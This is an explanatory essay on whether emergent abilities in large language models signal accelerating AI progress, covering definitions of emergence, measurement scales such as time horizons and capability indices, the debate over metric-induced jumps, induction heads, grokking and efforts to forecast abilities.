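# Whether emergent AI capabilities imply accelerating progress, and what acceleration would look like

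## What emergence and acceleration mean

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers make them more capable by enlarging the network, adding text and using more computing power for training. They also give newer models further training on solving problems. Most abilities improve gradually, but a few seem to appear suddenly. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller or weaker models lack it, larger or stronger models have it, and the weaker models' scores did not predict it. The usual example is adding three-digit numbers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats figures from an earlier survey in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) gets 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%.

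A model that suddenly does what its predecessors could not may or may not be a sign that AI progress as a whole is speeding up, because "emergent" and "accelerating" each have more than one meaning. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) listed four qualitative shifts in the field, which he dated to about 1995, about 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that trends would break "more and more often". Four events picked with hindsight are weak evidence, and Steinhardt conceded that selection and recency had probably biased the list. A longer list would still leave open which meanings of the two words apply.

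### Two senses of emergence

The older sense of emergence, which doesn't require rapid change, comes from the study of complex systems. Its best-known statement is *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. Large collections of particles have properties that can't be found by simple extrapolation from a few particles. His main example was superconductivity, which physicists took thirty years to explain even though they already had all the laws they needed. In *Emergence*, a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as the defining feature. The whole has a property that its parts lack, as when a piece of gold is shiny although a single gold atom is not.

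By that standard, everything a language model can do is emergent. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that programmers write the learning procedure and the model acquires its skills through training.

The newer sense developed from the older one in two steps. Steinhardt, following Anderson, used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for changes that are also sharp. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) then adapted his definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and dropped the distinction between the two terms. They defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They added that performance typically stays near random guessing up to some critical scale and then climbs well above it, and they called this a phase transition. CSET points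 out that the formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper plainly relies on both. Read literally, the definition would cover basketball skills that a professional player has now but lacked at age five. Later writers mostly kept the sharp reading. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reviewed around 100 papers, and Krakauer and colleagues found that the majority of them equate emergence with discontinuous appearance.

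"Emergence" now implies novelty, suddenness and unpredictability, but a phenomenon can have one without the others. Physics has clear examples, several of which McKenzie collects. Boiling is sudden without producing anything new in kind. Water's density drops abruptly, but liquid and vapour differ only in degree, and a suitable sequence of pressures and temperatures turns one into the other continuously. Glasses, by contrast, gain their new properties gradually. Unpredictability depends on who is predicting and from what information. Theorists foresaw Bose–Einstein condensation in dilute gases, a new state of matter, but not superconductivity. For language models, unpredictability means only that extending the curve of a given score from smaller models would have missed the jump. Another measurement of the same small models might have predicted it, and researchers still dispute how much of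 the suddenness would then remain.

Krakauer and colleagues propose a stricter definition of emergence. In their view, a network shows emergence only when it has formed a compact and useful internal description that stands in for a mass of detail. One candidate is a model that saw only lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and seems to have built an internal picture of the board. No scaling was involved, and they doubt whether even this case is secure. A jump in a score does not prove that a network has formed such a description. Their counterexample is a computer program that fails until its last loop is added, when its performance leaps though nothing has emerged. This is the most useful point in their paper for the question of pace, since it shows that a sudden gain can come from the last small piece of a long and steady effort.

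Emergence also differs from acceleration in that it is measured against scale rather than time. The graphs in Wei and colleagues' paper plot ability against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improve sharply at about 2×10²² operations for GPT-3 and about 10²³ for LaMDA. Better training data can also move the threshold. Such a graph doesn't show whether developers took a month or three years to cross the steep part, so showing acceleration requires a graph of ability over time.

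### Level, speed and acceleration

On such a graph, the level is how capable the best models are at a given date. The speed is how much the level rises in a year, and acceleration is an increase in that speed. Progress can be fast without accelerating, as when the level rises 50 points every year. The table shows four invented courses of progress over five years.

| Course | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Gain in each year |
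|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady line | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| One-off jump | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10, 10, 30, 10, 10 |
| Steeper line | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 |
| Steepening curve | 10 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 80 | 110 | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 |

In year 3 the one-off jump looks the most dramatic of the four, because it has just gained 30 points, three times its usual amount, and is now the highest. By year 5 it has dropped to third. It keeps a 20-point lead over the steady line, worth two years of ordinary progress, but its yearly gain has returned to 10 points. The steeper line accelerated once, after year 2, and has risen at a constant rate since. Only the steepening curve keeps accelerating, though it never gains more in a single year than the one-off jump gained in year 3.

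Measuring acceleration assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Consider a quantity that doubles every year, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. The yearly gains are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so on an ordinary axis the curve bends upward and progress seems to accelerate. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, the same numbers form a straight line and progress is steady. Both graphs are correct, but the first shows units added and the second shows doublings, so anyone who claims that progress is accelerating has to specify which measure they are using.

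### The scales in use

Pretraining loss is the oldest of the common measures. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its loss on that word is 3 bits. The model's loss is the average over a long text. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as models, data or compute grow. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the loss that can still be removed. Wei and colleagues note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, but CSET describes scores on single tasks as "more choppy".

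Effective compute combines bigger training runs and better methods in one number. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a model that uses twice the compute of an earlier one, with algorithms that need only half as much compute for the same result. Effective compute has then grown fourfold. More exactly, the measure is how much more compute developers would have needed to match the later model with the earlier algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. METR defined a threefold acceleration as two years in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018. This definition has a clear scale, baseline and period, but its weakness is in deciding what counts as "the same result". Earlier studies mostly compared models by how well they predicted text,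 which misses the gains of reasoning models (models that developers train to work through a problem at length before answering). METR instead relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge each model's economic value.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

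score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a number for how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fed in 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and let a computer find the capabilities and difficulties that fitted best. Models that had taken several benchmarks link the easy tests to the hard ones, so that GPT-2 and GPT-5 can share a scale although no single test suits both.

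The formula also shows why a raw benchmark score is a poor guide to acceleration. If α is 1 and capability rises in one-unit steps from three units below the difficulty to three above, the score goes 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%. The score speeds up until it reaches 50% and then slows down, even though capability rises steadily throughout.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, where the work was done, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times their successful attempts. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, and it does not mean that a model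 can run unattended for that long. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

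### Why the units matter

Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, with a straight line accounting for 85% of the variation. In their fitted formula, the horizon in minutes is about exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is capability. Equally spaced capabilities of 1.55, 2.10 and 2.65 therefore correspond to horizons of about 3 minutes, 24 minutes and 3 hours. For the same models on the same dates, the second step is as large as the first on the capability scale but more than seven times as large in minutes.

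Neither scale is naturally the right one. Physics gives independent grounds for saying that the step from 10 to 20 degrees on a thermometer is as much warming as the step from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has earned this property. Researchers observe success on tasks and infer the underlying capability, and the rule of inference sets the spacing. Some of this freedom is harmless with ECI. Epoch AI can stretch or shift the scale without bending a straight line, which is why GPT-5 scores 2.65 in the paper and 150 in the published index, where Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The choice of S-curve matters more, because other shapes could fit the benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently, though Lewis grants that the broad picture would change little. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, in the sense that ten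 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. That is a reasonable aim, but it is hard to check externally. The index had no human baseline when Epoch AI launched it, as someone conceded in a reply in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Hours also depend on whom one times, although they look more solid because labour has a price by the hour. METR's professionals come to each task with little context, and top engineers would be faster. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for human times could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. If such an error multiplies every horizon by the same factor, it changes the level but not the doubling time, which is a practical reason to read time horizons on a logarithmic axis. Press reports often treat the hours as ability itself. Coast FM's *AI is developing so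 fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told its readers that AI was becoming "twice as good" about every seven months, but the doubling was in the length of certain software tasks. Lewis shows the problem with reading the hours literally. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so a single update would count as a bigger advance than the whole previous history of AI. On a logarithmic axis, the same increase is about 1.3 doublings.

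A little calculus makes the problem general. Let L be the level on one scale and g(L) the same level on another, where g is any smooth rising function. Speed on the new scale is g′(L)·L′, and acceleration is

g′(L)·L″ + g″(L)·(L′)²

The first term carries over any acceleration on the old scale. The second comes from the curvature of g and is present even when progress on the old scale is steady (L″ = 0). A suitable choice of g can straighten any smoothly rising curve or make any straight line curve upward. The claim that AI progress is accelerating is therefore incomplete without a named scale and a reason to care about equal steps on it. Most researchers follow a convention of treating steady doubling of the time horizon, or a straight line on ECI, as constant speed, and a shrinking doubling time or a steepening line as acceleration.

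Changing the scale doesn't alter the order of the models or remove an abrupt change in speed. Suppose the speed of progress doubles from one month to the next. The level barely moves in that month, so g′(L) is practically the same before and after, and the speed doubles on every smooth scale. A sharp break in a trend is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a gentle upward curve, which another choice of axis could flatten. This argument assumes that g is smooth. Lewis suspects that it isn't, because both ECI and METR's task collection combine easier tests with newer, harder ones, and the switch from one set to the other can put a kink in the line even if the models improved at a steady pace.

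## How smooth improvement produces sudden abilities

A score that gives no credit for partial success can turn steady improvement into a sudden ability. Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability

P = pⁿ

If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 11% of the time. Its success rate reaches 35% at 90% accuracy and 90% at 99% accuracy. The rise from 50% to 80% is the largest gain in per-step accuracy, but it adds only 11 percentage points to the success rate, while the much smaller rise from 90% to 99% adds 55. The average number of mistakes per attempt shows no dramatic change, falling from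 5 to 2, then to 1, then to 0.1.

The jump comes later for longer tasks. To succeed half the time, a model needs a per-step success rate p of 0.933 on a ten-step task and 0.993 on a hundred-step task, so its error rate per step has to fall to roughly 0.7/n for a task of n steps. If a model family's error rate halved every year, it would succeed half the time on hundred-step tasks a little over three years after it did so on ten-step tasks, and the improvement at each length would look sudden.

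Treating mistakes as independent is only an approximation. If they cluster on the harder problems, complete success is more common than the formula predicts, and a model that can notice and repair a mistake doesn't need a perfect run. The exact numbers therefore mean little, but the curve would bend even if they were different.

### How a metric creates a jump

Wei and colleagues considered this explanation in 2022. They took six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and measured the models' loss on the correct answers as well as their scores. Loss fell as models grew, even among small models that scored no better than chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the sudden gains, because several emergent tasks are multiple-choice questions, which have no chain of steps whose success rates multiply. One is MMLU, an examination in 57 subjects. Models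 trained with about 10²² operations or fewer score no better than chance on it, while models trained with 3 to 5×10²³ do much better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a mathematical model and tested it. They began with a scaling law in which the loss on each token (a word or part of a word) falls as a power of the number of parameters N, and followed it through to the score:

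loss per token = (N/c)^α, where α is negative

chance that one token is right = exp(−loss)

chance that all L tokens are right ≈ exp(−loss)^L

The last line equals pⁿ, as before. The table applies this formula to an invented family of models whose loss falls to a quarter with every tenfold increase in size. Each answer is ten tokens long. Loss is measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

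| Relative size | Loss per token | One token right | All ten right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | under 0.001% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 78% | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.00625 | 99% | 94% | 0.06 |

The loss follows the same rule throughout, but a test that requires all ten tokens to be correct would show an ability appearing somewhere between size 10 and size 1,000. A small test makes the effect stronger, because a model that gets 0.2% of answers right on average will probably score zero on 100 questions and seem to lack the ability.

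Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the formula on four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, the improvement was smooth. After they added many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

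For other model families they had only published results to go on. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had catalogued on BIG-Bench appeared under just two of its 39 preferred metrics. One gives a point only when the output matches the target exactly, and the other only when the model ranks the right option first. For Google's LaMDA, whose outputs were public, they replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities lie from the right answer. The jumps disappeared. They also pointed out that with about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, some jumps would turn up by luck. (Their paper puts the number of combinations at about a million. The factors multiply to 88,000, which is still plenty.)

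"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes how researchers deliberately produced apparent jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear abruptly. Similarly, in networks that read handwritten characters, accuracy on single images rose steadily with size but seemed to leap when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of images right.

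These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump without any abrupt change in the model. They don't show that every jump arises this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues state that their paper doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". That claim has persisted, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still illustrates the debate with jumps that vanish under a smoother metric. However, experiments since 2023 have found jumps that remain under smoother metrics.

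### What a change of metric leaves unexplained

Many tasks that people care about are all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a proof with one false step isn't a proof. For the person who needs the program, the jump from almost never working to nearly always working is real, even if edit distance fell steadily. Snell, Wallace and colleagues make this objection in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede it when they write that the best metric depends on human preferences, which may have thresholds.

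A smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't show that an ability could have been predicted. Predicting when a model will pass a test requires knowing what value of the smooth measure corresponds to passing, and falling loss alone doesn't show this. Wei and colleagues admitted that their loss measurements didn't let them predict the scale at which any of the six tasks would emerge. They also recalled an expert forecast that went wrong. GPT-3, trained with about 3×10²³ operations, did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later managed the task with about eight times the compute, 2.5×10²⁴ operations, and without the major design change they had proposed.

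A smaller model can also succeed where larger ones fail. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks at which LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, had failed, possibly because its training data was better. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* adds that developers train a model only to predict the next word and don't specify which abilities it should acquire. Researchers can't choose a smooth metric for an ability they haven't thought to test.

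The most direct reply to the mirage argument is a jump that still appears under a smooth metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested them repeatedly during training, using 12 sets of tasks, and plotted each score against pretraining loss instead of model size. The scores for all three sizes fell on the same curves, so a small model trained for longer performed like a larger one with the same loss.

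On eight of the 12 sets, among them reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two collections of examination questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to improve. A loss of 2.2 nats corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of about one in nine (a geometric average). Du and colleagues proposed to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. If loss falls with size N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^a, where L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, a threshold at loss η becomes a threshold at the size

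N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/a)

which would explain why earlier researchers saw abilities appear at particular sizes.

Du and colleagues repeated the measurements on the examination questions with two continuous metrics, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score, and found the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but it never got better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. The models had stopped guessing confidently without learning anything about the answers. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found with the Brier score in LaMDA may also come from less confident guessing. Snell and colleagues also found that MMLU and a common-sense test still showed emergence when they measured the probability of the correct answer.

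Du and colleagues found that scores start to climb gradually, rather than jump, once the loss falls below the threshold. The threshold of 2.2 holds only for their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so nobody can use their graph to find the threshold for another developer's model. They add that larger models won't necessarily reach new thresholds.

### Abrupt changes inside models

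Besides jumps in models' scores, researchers have looked for jumps in how a model works, usually by following a single network through training. One of the first signs came from OpenAI's original GPT in 2018. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, recalls that the model became able to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones at some point during its month of training, when its performance "jumped" significantly.

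The best-studied case is in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 networks through training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. The advantage stayed below 0.15 nats until the network had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to roughly 0.4 nats, and it barely changed afterwards. In a large model, this rise takes up perhaps 1 or 2% of training.

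In the same window, the networks formed induction heads. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens the network draws on for its next prediction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a network with such heads predicts "leys" after a repeated "Durs". It also becomes worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed every earlier "Mrs".

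Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. Networks with a single layer can't form these heads and never gained much in-context learning. When the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough to form them, the improvement appeared in single-layer networks too, and it came earlier in deeper ones. In small networks made only of attention layers, removing the heads removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational, and for some of these models the researchers had only 15 snapshots of the whole training run.

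This change happens abruptly inside the model during training, and it isn't an artifact of the choice of test score. Yet it hardly counts as emergence in Wei's sense, which requires a sudden change as models get larger. Networks of very different sizes go through it at about the same point in training and end up with about the same advantage, so a graph of finished models against size would show no jump beyond the step from one layer to two.

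Grokking is another abrupt change during training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of data generated by simple mathematical rules. Some networks fitted their training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, then much later generalised perfectly. The smaller the dataset, the longer this took. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to a mismatch in how training error and test error depend on the overall size of the network's weights. They could produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and could remove it from the mathematical tasks where Power and colleagues had found it. So the delay depends on how researchers set up the training, and isn't a fixed property of the skill.

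It is unclear how much grokking matters for large language models, which rarely memorise their whole training text. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might fit some patterns, such as addition, long before it fits the rest. Researchers are still studying the cause of grokking even in small networks. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the existing explanations qualitative and looks for a measurable transition in the gradients, the corrections that training applies to a network's weights. One of its experiments has no separate test examples, so it shows abrupt learning but not the delayed generalisation that defines grokking.

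### Small models in 2025 and 2026

Physicists have described neural networks in terms of phase transitions since the 1990s. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites early work on networks that store memories and abruptly lose the ability to recall them when they hold too many. Recent experiments on small models show in more detail what changes and when.

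In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. The runs differed in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. The timing varied widely between runs, though larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

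To find the cause of the jump, the researchers then took the attention patterns a model had just after it and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. Adjusting up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed. This fits the case of the computer program that fails until its last loop is in place. The evidence comes from very small models and mostly from single prompts, but it is causal, and edit distance or partial credit can't account for it.

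They also built an artificial task that shows why such learning stalls. The network had to compute each output bit by checking whether 3 of the 16 input bits contained an odd number of ones. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer, so a partly correct attention pattern brings no reward. Here the all-or-nothing scoring is part of the learning problem itself. The total loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned the rule for another output bit. When the researchers nudged the network's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

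A network's design also affects how abrupt the change is. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares two kinds of attention on a copying task. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the loss fell discontinuously once the training set reached about 300 examples. With linear attention, a simplified version, the loss fell quickly but continuously, plateaued, and then declined more slowly.

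Pretraining loss can fall smoothly even if learning is often abrupt in detail, because loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions. Olsson and colleagues note that learning a skill such as arithmetic would make only a microscopic difference to the loss curve. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and others that language consists of many separate sub-tasks, which networks learn one by one. Thousands of small steps at different times would then add up to a smooth curve, and a complex ability would appear once a model had learned the last sub-task that ability requires. Schaeffer and colleagues call the idea very interesting but unproven. If it is right, a smooth overall trend is compatible with sudden individual abilities.

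### The part played by chance

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size, because training a large model many times would cost too much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times to see how results varied between runs at the same size. In one experiment, they taught networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between.

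As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average score. The most common outcome, however, switched abruptly from failure to success. If failed runs score close to zero, then

average score ≈ share of runs that succeed × average score of successful runs

Both factors can rise slowly while a developer who trains one model at each size sees repeated failure and then sudden success. With other seeds, the same experiment gives a smooth line. There was also a real threshold, since no network with fewer than three layers generalised. But some networks succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did, so the size at which a single series of models jumps is a poor guide to the smallest size that can learn the skill.

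To check whether exact-match scoring had produced the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and the clusters remained. They repeated the experiment with small Qwen models from Alibaba. For each run they reset the final layers to random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored near zero on MMLU. At 10% the runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. A model three times the size reliably reached that level at 10%. But pretraining loss varied smoothly among the runs, in a single group.

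The Qwen result concerns a modest skill, answering in multiple-choice form. Guessing earns 25%, so a run that scored zero had failed to answer in that form at all. Zhao and colleagues think that learning this format also drives the well-known jump on MMLU. The results of Du and colleagues fit that explanation poorly, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test in the same format. They attribute the difference between the two tests to the difficulty of the questions. Neither paper is conclusive, but in both, a split or a threshold remained under a continuous measure.

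### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when larger models would begin to manage a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, using only small models that still failed at it. They fine-tuned the small models, which means they trained them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning shifted the point of emergence towards weaker models, and more training examples shifted it further.

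They described the score as flat down to some level of pretraining loss E and rising in a straight line below it:

score = A · max(E − loss, 0) + B

They then fine-tuned the same weak models on different amounts of data D and fitted how the threshold moved:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

Reducing D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. The researchers fitted the formula to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested it against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one.

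This method gives only a short warning. On MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, it worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared (4.3 and 3.9 times less). On a common-sense test and a test of grammatical judgement, it needed models with about half the compute (1.9 and 2.3 times less). New generations of models have often been bigger steps than that. Barak notes that GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as the first GPT. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's success in predicting performance from models with a thousandth of the compute, on tasks where the ability had already begun to show. An ability's first appearance is therefore much harder to forecast than its steady improvement afterward.

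The researchers also forecast a case that nobody had yet observed. All three sizes of Meta's language model LLaMA 2 failed almost completely at APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, because the largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion. They also warned that fine-tuning on a single task may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills. That limit matters more now that developers use models as agents.

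Other researchers have tried to forecast abilities using finer-grained metrics, correlations across many model families and signs of change inside the network. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) addresses the forecasting problem for reasoning. The work on random seeds complicates all these methods. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast has to give both the chance that a training run will acquire the ability, which a single predicted threshold leaves out, and how well a successful run will perform.

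There is no longer serious doubt that a score can rise suddenly while the underlying change is steady, or that the underlying change is sometimes abrupt too. To tell which has happened, researchers have to name the series of models and the measurement, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends, and rule out an artefact before they look for a mechanism. A mechanism can develop gradually without changing behaviour until late in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that tests of a half-trained model give only limited assurance about the finished one.

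## Whether sudden abilities mean faster progress

A sudden ability doesn't show how fast models are improving, whether the jump comes from how the test is scored or from an abrupt change inside the model. Several new abilities in quick succession could mean that progress has sped up, or that steady progress has reached the thresholds of many abilities that happen to lie close together. A short calculation can distinguish between these two causes.

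### Counting thresholds

Let x(t) be the underlying capability of the best model at time t, and suppose that the model can do a task as soon as x reaches the task's threshold, and not before. F(x) is the number of tasks whose thresholds lie at or below x, and f(x) is their density, the number of thresholds per point of capability. New abilities then appear at the rate

f(x)·x′

and this rate changes by

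f′(x)·(x′)² + f(x)·x″

The term containing f′ comes from crowding and is positive wherever thresholds become denser as capability rises, even if capability rises at constant speed. Only the term containing x″ is acceleration. Every ability in this model arrives suddenly, so suddenness doesn't help distinguish crowding from acceleration.

Suppose that capability rises by 1 point a month and that 120 tasks have thresholds spread evenly over 60 points. Two abilities then appear suddenly each month for five years, with no acceleration. If instead 60 of the thresholds lie between points 20 and 30, and the other 60 are spread evenly over the remaining 50 points, about one ability appears each month until month 20, then six a month for ten months, then about one a month again. An observer in month 25 would see abilities arriving five times as fast as a year earlier, although capability was still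 rising by 1 point a month. The table gives the number of new abilities per month in both cases and adds a case of real acceleration, in which capability rises by 2 points a month after month 20.

| Months | Even thresholds, steady speed | Crowded thresholds, steady speed | Even thresholds, speed doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 21–30 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 31–40 | 2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 41–60 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 (no tasks left) |

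Crowding produces a bigger burst here than real acceleration appears to produce. The acceleration also seems to stop abruptly in month 40, because the models have completed every task on the list.

Dividing the change by the rate itself gives the proportional change:

(f′/f)·x′ + x″/x′

The acceleration term, x″/x′, doesn't contain f, so a real speed-up raises the count by the same proportion in every collection of tasks that depends on x, while crowding differs from one collection to another. A burst of new abilities on one test suite is therefore weak evidence of a speed-up until other suites show it too. As with any measure of acceleration, the split between the two terms depends on the scale chosen for x.

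Thresholds can cluster for at least two reasons. Many tasks may require the same missing skill, just as every multiple-choice test requires the ability to answer in that format. Test writers also choose where the thresholds lie, and Lewis points out that they design benchmarks to separate current models from those expected soon, which places thresholds just beyond the reach of the best models. A steady stream of newly passed tests therefore partly reflects how quickly people write new ones.

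### Sudden skills and a smooth total

The hypothesis that networks learn language as many separate sub-tasks comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, who also worked out what it implies for pretraining loss. They call the pieces quanta and assume that a network either has a given piece or lacks it, and that it learns the most useful ones first. The pieces differ greatly in how often a network needs them, with the kth piece helping in a share of predictions proportional to

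k^−(α+1)

Each piece that the network lacks costs some extra loss on the predictions that need it. Adding up the shares of all the pieces beyond the nth gives

loss after n pieces ≈ a + c·n^(−α)

where a is the loss that no further learning removes and c is a constant. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the result is the familiar power law for loss against size. Returns diminish because each new skill is useful less often than the one before.

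Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that this can happen. It had 500 subtasks, each a puzzle about odd and even bits like the one Baherwani and colleagues used. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a point that differed between subtasks. The average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, following a power law as the researchers added neurons, data or training steps.

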